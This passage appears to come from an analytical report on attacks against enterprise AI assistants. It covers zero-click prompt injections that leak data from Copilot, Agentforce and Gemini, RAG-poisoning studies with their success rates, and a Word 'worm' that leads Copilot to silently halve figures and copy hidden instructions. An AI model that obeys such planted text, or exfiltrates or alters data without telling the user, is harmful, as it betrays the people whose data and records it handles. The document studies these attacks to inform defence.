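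### One email for many questions

An attacker can't choose what the employee asks, and an email about parental leave will probably be retrieved only for questions about leave. So Aim's team wrote one very long email, since search software usually retrieves each chunk of a message separately. Each part covered a different subject that employees often ask about, such as joining the company or taking leave, and repeated the instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

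Copilot is more likely to retrieve a hostile email that covers many topics. For illustration, suppose an employee asks 20 unrelated questions a week, and a short hostile email ranks high enough to be retrieved for 1% of all questions. The chance that Copilot retrieves it at least once that week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a long email has ten parts that each match a different 1% of questions, it matches 10% in total, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

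Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't tune the text to that model. A plain list of likely subjects was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often this worked. A message that repeats the same request under ten headings would look odd to anyone who opened it, but the attack doesn't depend on anyone doing so. A mail filter could look for the repetition.

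### The claim that no setting could have stopped it

Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. The claim about users is slightly too strong, because an employee who never used Copilot was safe. The claim about settings matters more, because it counts against the view that existing permissions are enough. A company could have had tidy permissions, a second factor at every login and full audit logs, and a stranger could still have used its assistant to steal data. The prediction that attackers need an account is therefore wrong, at least for Copilot in early 2025.

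Defenders of the view can reply that EchoLeak was a bug that Microsoft fixed before it did any harm, which is how software security normally works. But the fix was slow. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that his team reported the problem in January. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, then found related problems in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar problem to them.

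He also attributed the problem to the design of agents rather than an ordinary bug, because they use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". If he is right, similar attacks should keep working after each patch.

### Email again: ReLeak

Cato Networks, a security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and its team became part of Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on December 3, 2026. All three began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked a normal question, but they differed in how the data left.

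| Route out | How it worked | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server | September 17 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software followed the link | November 11 |
| Bing | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data on | November 15 |

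The patch dates come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The route through generated files is the hardest for an employee to notice. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing the window after seeing something strange in Copilot's answer would not have stopped the leak.

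The code interpreter is a closed-off area where Copilot can run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft promised in its documentation that nothing could enter or leave it over the network. A security team could reasonably have relied on that promise when deciding to leave the feature on. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can also use the interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those agents.

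Microsoft had already patched a similar route through Bing in June 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes SearchLeak, an attack by the security vendor Varonis that used this route to send data out after one click by the victim. Cato reported its three attacks between July 29 and August 20, so within about two months of the patch, a researcher had a version that needed no click.

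ReLeak weakens the argument that EchoLeak was an ordinary bug. Microsoft had changed its defences since 2025, but its classifiers still failed to block any of the three attacks. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot wouldn't carry out blunt commands from an email, but instructions that resembled a legitimate request could mislead it. OpenAI describes the same difficulty when it compares recognizing such messages to detecting a lie. Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made".

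The result weakens the case for screening content less than it may seem to. Cato used AI agents to find the weak points. Antipov reports that the agents, directed by the researchers, wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Some attempts clearly failed, and without knowing how many, nobody can calculate the share that Microsoft's defences stop. But an attacker could automate the search in the same way, and a high refusal rate would mostly just delay a patient attacker.

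After Cato reported the flaws, Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to close the one in the code interpreter and 83 to 109 days to close the other two, depending on whether the count starts from the latest or earliest report date. Anyone who had found the same flaws independently could have used them during that time.

### A public web form: ForcedLeak

An attacker who sends an email has to wait for someone to ask the assistant a question that matches it. A form on a company's website can remove that wait. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that turns form submissions into records of possible customers, called leads. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, conference visitors and people who respond to marketing campaigns fill in these forms. An employee then asks an AI agent to process each lead, so the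 agent will read whatever the stranger wrote.

In September 2025, the security firm Noma demonstrated an attack it named ForcedLeak, in which its researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, to process the lead, it carried out the hidden instructions as well as her request. It looked up other leads and put their email addresses in the URL of an image, though it could query the customer records more widely. The attack didn't depend on a mistake by the employee, since processing leads was her job.

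The data got out because Salesforce's approved list still included a web domain that the company had let expire. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. According to Willison, the researchers bought it, and the leads' details arrived in their server's logs. Guest accounts that stay open after a project ends cause the same kind of problem, because the approval stays in force after the reason for it has ended.

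According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce had fixed it by September 8. Those 42 days were much shorter than the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted its agents to sending output to trusted addresses. Neither change removed text that strangers had already submitted, and a hostile lead from August would still have been in the customer records in October. Customers were therefore also advised to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

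ForcedLeak is the clearest case for controlling text before an assistant can use it. A company can't vet everyone who fills in a sales form, but it could limit the form to a name, an email address and a menu choice, which would leave much less room for instructions. The form would also lose the free-text box where real customers explain what they want, which is presumably what the sales team most wants to read.

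### Shared files and invitations

Google's Gemini Enterprise searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. In December 2025, Noma published an attack on it called GeminiJack. An outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document and sends it to an employee. When someone later makes an ordinary search that retrieves the item, the instructions cause Gemini to search the sources it can reach and put what it finds in the address of an image, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

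Calendar invitations are an often overlooked way for outsiders to put text where a company assistant can read it. Many calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so the text may reach the assistant before the recipient declines. A security team that identifies outside writers only from the list of guest accounts would miss this channel.

The attacker in these cases has to write the instructions in advance, without knowing what the company's files contain. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack without this limitation. When a user asks Copilot about a malicious document, the document opens a live channel between the attacker and that conversation. The attacker can then send Copilot a request, read the answer and decide what to ask for next. Lahav works for Rubrik, another security vendor, and demonstrated the attack on video in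 August 2026.

ChatMate starts when the user chooses to ask about the document, so she has more chance to be suspicious than with EchoLeak. But it gives the attacker something close to an employee's own use of Copilot. An instruction written in advance might ask for "financial data" and return last year's canteen budget. An attacker who reads the replies can see that this is useless and ask about a planned merger instead.

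### Support tickets

In 2025, Cato demonstrated an attack through support tickets in Atlassian's service desk software. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then asks an AI model connected to the company's Atlassian account to handle the ticket, and the model follows the instructions with the engineer's access. It adds internal data to the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

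The data leaves in the reply, which a support system has to be able to send to strangers. The attack uses no image, link or outside server, so a list of trusted web addresses like the one Salesforce introduced would not stop it. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a reply may use only what all its recipients are allowed to read. That rule would block the attack, but it would also stop the model from quoting an internal repair guide to a customer unless somebody had approved the guide for customers.

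### A supplier's account

EchoLeak worked from any sender, so a company might respond by letting its assistant read mail only from known business partners. That would keep out most strangers, but not one who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. The stranger's message would come from the supplier's real account, and the record of its origin would correctly name that account but couldn't show who was using it.

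Stolen accounts weaken the case for requiring a verified origin for every passage. If the company gives known suppliers more weight than strangers, it also gives more weight to anyone who has stolen a supplier's password. Trusting each source only on certain subjects would also help. A carton supplier's email might count as evidence about delivery dates but not about its own bank details, and the assistant should never treat anything in it as an instruction.

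The record of origin would have been very useful in the other email cases, though. Mail software can detect whether a message came from outside the company, and neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak involved a forged internal sender. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He similarly argues that an email from outside should not be able to refer to internal data at all. The software had the information to enforce that rule, but it put the email and the internal documents into the same prompt.

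### Closing the way in or the way out

A vendor can respond to such an attack by stopping the hostile text from reaching the model or by stopping the data from leaving afterwards. Most published fixes stop the data from leaving.

| Attack | Route out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams service on the approved list | A fix on Microsoft's servers, and reportedly some limits on external messages |
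| ForcedLeak | An expired domain on the approved list | Salesforce recovered the domain and limited output to trusted addresses |
| GeminiJack | An image address | Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems |
| ReLeak | Code interpreter, generated files and Bing | Microsoft patched each route separately |

Salesforce described its list of trusted addresses as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it expects some injections to succeed. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that prompt injection was still a "complex and evolving area".

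Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Stripping links did not prevent ReLeak, because its emails only needed to contain instructions. Excluding external mail should have prevented it, since all three attacks depended on Copilot retrieving the message, but few companies would want an assistant that can't read a client's email.

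GeminiJack is harder to classify. Google's changes affected retrieval, so they may have made it harder for outsiders to get content into the assistant, but Gemini Enterprise still has to read shared documents and invitations to be useful.

It makes sense to start by limiting how data can leave an assistant. Sales forms and mailboxes have to accept text from strangers, but few employees would miss images loaded from unknown websites. Willison made the same point about outgoing communication in general. But an assistant can send data out in many ways, and vendors keep adding more. In the 18 months after EchoLeak became public, researchers got data out of Copilot through Bing, saved files and code execution. Microsoft had added or extended such features to make Copilot more useful, and each one needed its own patch.

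Lists of approved addresses also proved weaker than they look. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Bing attack all sent data through an address the vendor trusted. Checking a list for hostile sites would not have flagged Teams or Bing. Someone would have had to check whether each approved service could forward requests elsewhere, and whether the company still owned every domain on the list.

This favours a general rule over a series of patches. With the labels that Costa and colleagues describe, the software would block or query any attempt by the model to send out private data after reading an outsider's email, whichever feature it used. Developers would still have to apply the rule to each new feature, and they could miss one. Microsoft believed Copilot's code interpreter had no network connection, and a rule based on that belief would not have checked it.

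None of these fixes would address false content, such as the forged letter about a supplier's bank details. Security firms have concentrated on data theft, so the demonstrations provide little evidence of how often such a forgery would work.

### Demonstrations and victims

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim's own product, and SecurityWeek mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. Such firms have much more reason to publish attacks that work than attempts that fail.

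Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed the flaws and changed their products, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real. It is less clear how often the attacks would succeed outside a test, where the mailbox is busy and researchers don't choose the employee's questions. None of the accounts of EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or ReLeak gives an attack success rate.

Those accounts do not identify a victim either. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. This carries some weight because Microsoft runs Copilot and the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service. Cato said on December 3, 2026, that it knew of no ReLeak victims or real attacks. That is weaker evidence because Cato cannot generally see what happens in other companies' Copilot accounts.

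Victims might not know they were attacked. In EchoLeak, the answer didn't cite the email, and in ReLeak, the data could leave after the employee had finished. A customer with Microsoft's standard audit plan who read about ReLeak on the day it was published could look back 180 days, to June 6. That covers the period after Cato's reports, but perhaps not the whole time the flaws existed.

The promotional links that Microsoft reported in February 2026 show that outsiders will plant text to influence assistants when there is money in it. But these links were meant to advertise, and a company that wants to be recommended risks much less than a criminal who steals customer records, so the number of links is a poor guide to how often theft happens.

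### The data that would settle it

A rough estimate of how often outsiders succeed needs four numbers. Let *N* be the number of hostile messages that reach a company's mailboxes, forms and shared folders in a year. Let *r* be the share of them that the assistant retrieves, *f* the share of those whose instructions the model follows, and *e* the share of those in which the data gets out. Then

thefts per year = *N* × *r* × *f* × *e*.

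With invented values of 1,000 messages for *N* and 5%, 20% and 10% for *r*, *f* and *e*, the result is one theft a year. If *N* is 10 instead, the result is one theft a century. The demonstrations show that *r*, *f* and *e* were all above zero for certain products at certain times, but they don't measure *N*, which depends on how many criminals are trying.

Vendors could supply most of these figures without naming a customer:

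- how many outside messages their classifiers flag per million, and how many of a random sample of unflagged ones turn out on inspection to contain instructions for an AI
- how often an assistant retrieves a message that the classifier later flags
- how often it then tries to send data to an address the user didn't ask for, and how many of those attempts succeed

The random sample matters most because a count of flagged messages covers only the attacks that a classifier can recognize, and both EchoLeak and ReLeak got past one.

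After each patch, a vendor could also search its logs for earlier use of the same route and publish the result, along with how far back the logs go. "No customers affected" would mean much more if the company also stated that it had checked every request since the feature's launch. Microsoft is well placed to do this for ReLeak, because the Bing requests, the background processing of files and the code all ran on its own systems.

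## How many documents an attacker must control

A stranger who gets one email into the accounts mailbox, or a warehouse worker who shares one file with the whole firm, controls one of the many thousands of documents that an assistant can search. If an attack takes hundreds of documents, the company can largely ignore both people and watch for bulk uploads, but if it takes only one, everyone who can add a document matters. The fewer documents an attack takes, the harder it is to argue that permissions and trust in staff are enough, and the stronger the case for controls on writing before documents are indexed.

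In laboratory tests, an attacker usually needs to control between one and five texts for each targeted question. Sceptics argue that the laboratory systems were simpler than real ones, and some 2026 research supports them.

### Two conditions for success

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 study that much of this research builds on, set out two conditions. The assistant must retrieve the planted text when somebody asks the target question, and the text must then steer the model to the attacker's answer. A text can meet one condition and fail the other. A page full of the right words may rank first and convince no model, while a convincing page that matches nobody's question never reaches one. *InceptionRAG* writes the attacker's aim as a product of two probabilities:

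success = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, once retrieved).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant retrieves a false page for 60% of the ways employees phrase a question, and that the assistant's answer follows that page in 70% of those cases. The attack's success rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%.

The formula doesn't include the size of the knowledge base, which matters only if a larger collection contains more genuine passages that rank above the planted one. PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question in collections of millions of passages and reported success rates of 90% or more. Natural Questions, one of those collections, has about 2.7 million passages, so five texts are roughly 0.0002% of the total.

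### Attacks with one or two texts

Researchers have since reduced the number of texts an attacker needs. Three attacks from August and September 2026 used questions from the same public sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO).

| Attack | Planted texts per question | Passages retrieved | What the attacker knows or can do | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG (Zhurekbay and colleagues) | 1, of up to 100 words | 5 | Knows the question, the right answer and the wrong one | Eight, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 31–94% |
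| *ToxicRAG* | 1, of about 220 words | 5 | Knows the question and the wrong answer | Four small ones | 61–91% |
| *InceptionRAG* | 2 | 10 | Also puts up to 25 queries per question to the live system | Three commercial ones | 80–90% |

DenialRAG is a one-document attack whose text mentions the correct answer and explains it away. It succeeded on 86–94% of questions with Mistral-7B and 31–44% with GPT-5.5. In the same tests, another one-document attack, which presents the false answer as a recent update, succeeded on 69–91% of questions with GPT-5.5. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model resists others. Zhurekbay and colleagues scored responses by exact text matching, which may overstate DenialRAG's success because a text that discusses both answers may well prompt the model to mention both.

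The *ToxicRAG* results call for more caution. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each question, so nearly half of the index was false. For HotpotQA, a third was false. Only the MS MARCO index, with 9,139 genuine passages, resembled even a small company's collection, and the success rate there was the lowest, at 61–63%. Most of the failures on MS MARCO occurred because the search didn't return a planted text. It returned one for 66% of questions, and these small models then gave the false answer almost every time.

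*InceptionRAG* searched the full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. It splits the false claim between two texts, neither of which states it, and the model reaches the wrong answer by combining them. The attack relies on testing different wordings by asking the live system questions, and without that step its success rate fell to between 22% and 65%. A stranger who emails a company usually can't question its internal assistant, but an employee can, and so can a customer if the company has put the assistant on its website.

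Each of these rates comes from a limited number of questions, so small differences between attacks mean little. With 100 questions and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about ten percentage points either way.

### Several documents that lean the same way

An attacker with more documents can make each one less conspicuous. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five paragraphs per question, each designed to be about 80% harmless. One paragraph might dwell on details that favour the false answer, while another treats that answer as common knowledge. They tested 108 combinations of question set, search method, number of passages retrieved, number of databases and model.

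They report that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points. This is presumably because more of the slanted paragraphs reached the model together. Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered the rate by 8.4 points, but planting the paragraphs in that copy too raised it by 11 points, more than cancelling the reduction. If a company syncs a wiki into a second system, this last result could occur without further effort by the attacker, because the sync would copy the false pages along with the genuine ones.

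This attack suits a group of colleagues, or one person with several accounts, better than a lone stranger. It would also be hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding that has spread through a department.

### What chunking and reranking do to old attacks

Most early tests indexed each short text whole and passed the highest-ranked ones straight to the model. Many real systems cut documents into chunks and then use a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each passage and scores how well the passage answers it. Ordinary search by meaning compares separately computed embeddings of the question and the passage. A text written to match the question's embedding can therefore rank high in the search but score low with the reranker.

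*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chunking and reranking weaken poisoning attacks. With search alone, PoisonedRAG's method succeeded on 84–93% of questions across six models and the same three question sets. With chunking and reranking added, it succeeded on 12–17%. A more elaborate attack fell from 88–96% to 27–37%. The older figures are therefore a very poor forecast of how often these attacks would succeed against a real system.

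The researchers then designed an attack for the longer pipeline, which brought the success rate back to 89–96%. Their attacker practised on openly available models of the same general type as the target's and didn't know the target's chunk size. The extra steps had protected the system mainly because earlier attackers hadn't planned for them.

Part of the original drop may also be due to the test's small chunks. Nie and colleagues found that when PoisonedRAG's texts were split into chunks of 128 characters, or only about 20 words, the best chunk kept 32% of the full text's similarity to the question. With the overlapping 800-token chunks that OpenAI uses by default, any passage of up to 400 tokens, or around 300 words, appears whole in at least one chunk. A company with those settings can't rely on chunking to break up a short false note.

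*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had already found in February that chunking weakened earlier attacks. Its own attack hid one text of about 31 words per question inside a longer, harmless document, and the target system split documents into 128-token chunks. On questions about Harry Potter, this attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. Rewording the questions reduced the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40–50%, and that of Confundo by 7%. The attacker had no access to the target system and couldn't query it, which makes this result harder to dismiss than *InceptionRAG*'s.

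The two studies found different effects from reranking, probably because they used rerankers differently. With a reranker added, Hu and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 78% of questions, and the best earlier attack on 55%, about the same as before. In the Confundo test, the reranker seems only to have reordered passages that the model was going to read anyway. In the test by Nie and colleagues, it chose a few passages from a longer list, so it could remove the planted one. A company that relies on a reranker for protection should therefore check that it discards passages as well as sorting them.

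### Hybrid search and the words of the question

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether hybrid search, which combines search by meaning with search by keyword, stops planted text. If *v* is a passage's score for meaning and *b* its score for shared words, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

score = α*v* + (1 − α)*b*,

where α sets the balance. Take α = 0.5 and invented scores. A planted text with *v* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 gets 0.55, while a genuine page with *v* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.6 gets 0.65. Search by meaning alone would have put the planted text first.

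Thornton's attack needs two documents to appear together in the top five results. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security, both appeared in 19 of 50 attempts with search by meaning and in none with hybrid search. When Thornton also tuned the documents for keywords, both appeared in all 25 attempts, though in a sample of only 2,000 posts. The paper reports a lower success rate for the tuned attack, 20–44%, because it excludes documents that also turn up for ordinary questions. Such appearances would matter to a spy who wants to stay hidden but might not matter to an employee who plants a false leave policy.

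In November, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tried a much cruder method, planting one text per question that contained the question itself. With hybrid search, that text reached the top ten for all 300 questions in one collection and for 89% of 323 questions in another. The contrast with Thornton's zero is smaller than it looks, because a text that repeats the question matches it by keyword as well as by meaning, and getting one text into the top ten is easier than getting two into the top five.

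An attacker can get planted text retrieved by knowing only a few words of a question. For questions with at least eight significant words, Sung and colleagues gave the attacker a few of those words at random and let them plant five texts. Planted text reached the top ten results for 39.5% of questions when the attacker had two words, and for 89.5% with four. The two collections tested held only 5,183 and 3,633 documents, so planted text faced less competition from genuine text than it would in a large company.

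Once retrieved, a planted text must also change the model's answer, which Sung and colleagues didn't test. In their results, one planted text rarely pushed out the genuine evidence. In the first collection, the share of questions with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten fell only from 66.3% to 64.7%. In most such cases, the model would receive both versions, and its answer would depend on which one it followed. Thornton tested that step separately by giving models the planted documents along with five harmless ones in 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3 followed the planted text in 7 of them and Llama 4 in 14.

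### How each step changes the 42%

The table applies these findings to the false page from the earlier example. Each row changes one thing about the starting case, and all the numbers are invented.

| Change | Retrieved | Decides the answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Chunking splits the false page | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| A reranker discards the page half the time | 30% | 70% | 21% |
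| Hybrid search, and the page shares few words with the question | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| The assistant retrieves 20 passages instead of 5 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| The correct policy always appears beside the page | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| The attacker adapts the page to the whole pipeline | 90% | 70% | 63% |

Retrieving more passages brings in the false page more often, but also brings in more genuine text to compete with it. These effects nearly cancel here. Retrieving more passages helps the attacker when several planted texts support one another, as in the tests by Pereira and colleagues.

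An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to mislead someone when many people ask. If 20 employees each ask in their own words and their results are independent, the 14% success rate in the hybrid search row means the chance that at least one of them gets the false answer is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. One misled clerk may be enough for an attacker who plants a forged account number. The damage from a wrong figure in the travel policy grows with the number of people misled, so a 14% success rate is a third as bad as 42%.

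### From public questions to a company's files

A company's files differ from these test collections in some ways that help attackers and others that help defenders. Repetition helps defenders. In the *ToxicRAG* tests, the index held little more than one genuine passage per question for Natural Questions and two for HotpotQA. A company's parental leave policy may exist as a current PDF, last year's PDF, an intranet summary and several slide decks. If most of them give the same figure, they outnumber a single false page. Software that removes duplicates from the search results before the model reads them would remove much of that advantage.

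Versions of the same document often disagree, which probably helps the attacker because a false page can pass for the latest update. Posing as an update was the approach that worked best on GPT-5.5. A model's training also helps less with one firm's leave policy than with public questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, whereas a real assistant already gets some answers wrong because of old files.

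Access limits reduce how many people a planted page can reach, but they also remove some of the files it competes with. If an employee is allowed to open 2,000 of a company's 500,000 files, a false page shared with all staff competes with only those 2,000 when she asks a question.

Of the collections in these studies, the one most like a company's is a set of 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor, which Thornton used for a small trial. In all three scenarios, attack documents written for a different collection were never retrieved, and those tuned with the vendor collection's own embedding model ranked first or second. Three scenarios are too few to establish a rate, and few employees could find out which embedding model their assistant uses. But Confundo worked on embedding models it hadn't been trained on, and the ConfusedPilot team changed Copilot's answers without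 knowing its embedding model, using one file among 100 genuine ones on the subject.

One well-aimed document is therefore probably enough for some questions at most companies, especially if the writer is an insider who knows how colleagues phrase things and what the current policy says. The sceptics are right that the published rates of 80% or 90% are poor estimates of how often this would work. But the failure of older attacks against fuller pipelines is weak evidence of lasting protection, because attackers who adapted to those pipelines regained most or all of their lost effectiveness.

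### An experiment that would settle it

*ToxicRAG* itself calls for tests on full collections, with a fixed set of questions and systems like those in commercial use. A decisive test would use a real company's files. The company would copy its knowledge base, including old versions, duplicates and permissions, into a closed test system and run its usual assistant there. Researchers would draw 200 questions from the assistant's logs, in the employees' own words, and check the correct answers with the people responsible for each subject.

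Volunteers with ordinary accounts would then write the false pages. They would know the subject of each question but not its wording, and couldn't see the search settings. One group could write one page per question, another could write five, and a third would send one email each from outside the company. For every question, the researchers would record whether the search found the planted text, whether it reached the model, and whether a human reader judged that the answer endorsed it. They would also run every question without planted text to count the errors that the company's own files already cause.

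With 200 questions, a measured rate of 42% would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is precise enough to distinguish between the two sides' positions. If one page from an ordinary account changed 2% of the answers, the company would do better to spend its money on cleaning up old files. At 40%, every folder that all staff can write to would need the kind of control companies now give their payment systems.

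## When the assistant writes back

An attacker may need to plant only one document, because an AI assistant that saves reports, notes and memories can copy text from its sources into them and later retrieve it. At the invented firm, text from a stranger's email could then reach people well beyond the 12 accounts staff. A company that relies on permissions needs such spread to be rare, or at least easy to notice.

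### The Word document that copies its own instructions

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated this kind of spread on July 28, 2026. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents from source files. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, unaware that an attacker has broken into the site.

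1. She gives Copilot the market analysis as source material for a financial report.
2. Copilot follows instructions hidden in the analysis and changes the company's own figures in her report.
3. It also copies the hidden instructions into the report.
4. She saves the report and shares it with colleagues.
5. One of them uses it as a source for another report, and Copilot again changes the figures and copies the instructions.

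After step 3, the attack no longer needs the market analysis or the website.

In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every figure in a quarterly report and mentioned neither the change nor the copying, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. The instructions were in small white text on a white background. Copilot removes formatting before it passes text to the model, so the model received words that the employee couldn't see. She didn't have to choose the hostile file, because Copilot could find it while searching her OneDrive for relevant material, even if it was a download she had forgotten about.

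A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and researchers had already built one out of text. Morris II (2024) was an instruction that spread between AI email assistants by getting each one to pass it on. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a widely used office suite. It spreads more slowly than an email worm could, because at every step a person has to draft something from an affected file and share the result.

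Somebody would probably also notice the halving, because a sales figure of £8 million would become £4 million in the first report, £2 million in a report drafted from that one and £1 million in the next. But a false sentence, such as a claim that a supplier has passed its safety audit, would stay the same however often Copilot copied it.

### Two fixes in five months

Måløy gave Microsoft the exact text of his attack, along with videos, and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. He extended that twice.

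| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms it and starts work on a fix |
| April 3 | Microsoft releases a new editing feature as the first fix |
| April 9 | The original wording no longer works, but a new wording does, and Måløy reports it as a separate case |
| June 8 | Microsoft asks him to wait until July 15 |
| July 14 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as the second fix |
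| July 15 | The attack works and spreads on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
| July 28 | Måløy publishes, 144 days after his report, with the attack still working |

Microsoft then told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" and was continuing to strengthen its safeguards. TechRadar reports that Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix. The company's statement is consistent with Måløy's last test if Microsoft meant that it had addressed only the particular wordings he had sent. That would do little to protect customers, because an attacker can try new wordings. Måløy got past the first fix within six days and the second within one.

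He thinks the attack is hard to stop because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text has already affected the model. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A separate program could check documents first, but iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* explains that to recognize such an attack, the program would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects. David C doubts that hidden instructions will ever disappear for a similar reason.

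Måløy published the mechanism but withheld the wording, arguing that companies can't reduce a risk they haven't heard of. He advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, check attachments before using them with Copilot, and review what Copilot produces. Those checks help only if people know what to look for. Someone who just reads the report through will miss the white text, and won't notice that the figures have been halved unless they compare them with the company's accounts.

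Microsoft has 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026). That gives an idea of how many people could be exposed, though many may never draft a document from an outside file.

### A trusted colleague's name on the file

The spread also changes who appears to have written the text. Suppose a finance analyst at the invented firm drafts the quarterly report from the hostile market analysis, and the planning manager then bases a budget plan on her report.

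| File | Author in the file history | Others whose text or instructions shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | None inside the company | The market researchers and the attacker |
| Quarterly report | The finance analyst | The market researchers and the attacker |
| Budget plan | The planning manager | The finance analyst, the market researchers and the attacker |

The file history is correct, since the analyst and the manager did save those files. But a system that gives more weight to the finance department's documents will now give more weight to the attacker's figures, and a rule that accepts revenue figures only from finance will accept them too. Biba's strict policy prevents this by never letting a copy rank higher than its source. An ordinary file history allows it, because each new file is credited to whoever saved it.

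In the failed attack in the ConfusedPilot tests, Bob could see Eve's name beside the false sales figures and had reason to question her. A reader who doubts the budget plan will probably ask the planning manager, who will refer him to the finance analyst. She will say the report is hers. If the company suspects sabotage, its logs will also lead to her, and she may struggle to prove she didn't type the figures herself.

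False content can also spread without a hidden instruction. Once the halved figures are in a saved report, people will copy them into slides and emails as they would any other figures. ConfusedPilot also considers this kind of spread. Even if Microsoft stopped Copilot from copying instructions, the reports Copilot had already altered would remain in the index.

### Errors that nobody planted

The same thing can happen by mistake. Suppose a saleswoman asks the assistant how much notice a customer must give to cancel a delivery. No document contains the answer, and the model guesses 14 days. The correct answer is five days, but only the logistics manager knows that. The saleswoman finds the model's answer plausible and puts it in a guide for new staff.

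A month later, a colleague asks the same question. The assistant retrieves the guide and answers "14 days." Its first answer was a guess without a source, but this one cites a company document with an employee's name on it. The colleague then adds the figure to a list of answers for customers, and the next person who asks gets two sources that agree.

Screening can't catch this error, because no page gives the right figure. A company that traces the answer will reach the saleswoman's guide, but she may not remember where she got the number unless she kept her conversation with the assistant. In 2024, an administrator caught Copilot naming the wrong email folder because he knew the subject, which stopped the error before it could be copied into a document.

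Small error rates could add up. In an invented example, if the firm's 1,500 staff save 400 documents written by the assistant each week and 1% contain a serious error, the knowledge base gains about 200 such documents a year. These errors are not fully comparable to attacks, because an attacker chooses a question that people will ask and writes a page to match it, whereas most accidental errors concern things that nobody will look up. But the firm may well have far more accidental errors than attackers.

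### Memories

An assistant's writing also lasts in places other than documents. Many assistants keep a memory of each user, and some agents use skills, which are saved instructions for repeated tasks.

| Store | Who can get text into it | Whose work it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Generated documents | The user, and anyone whose text the assistant draws on | Everyone who may open the file |
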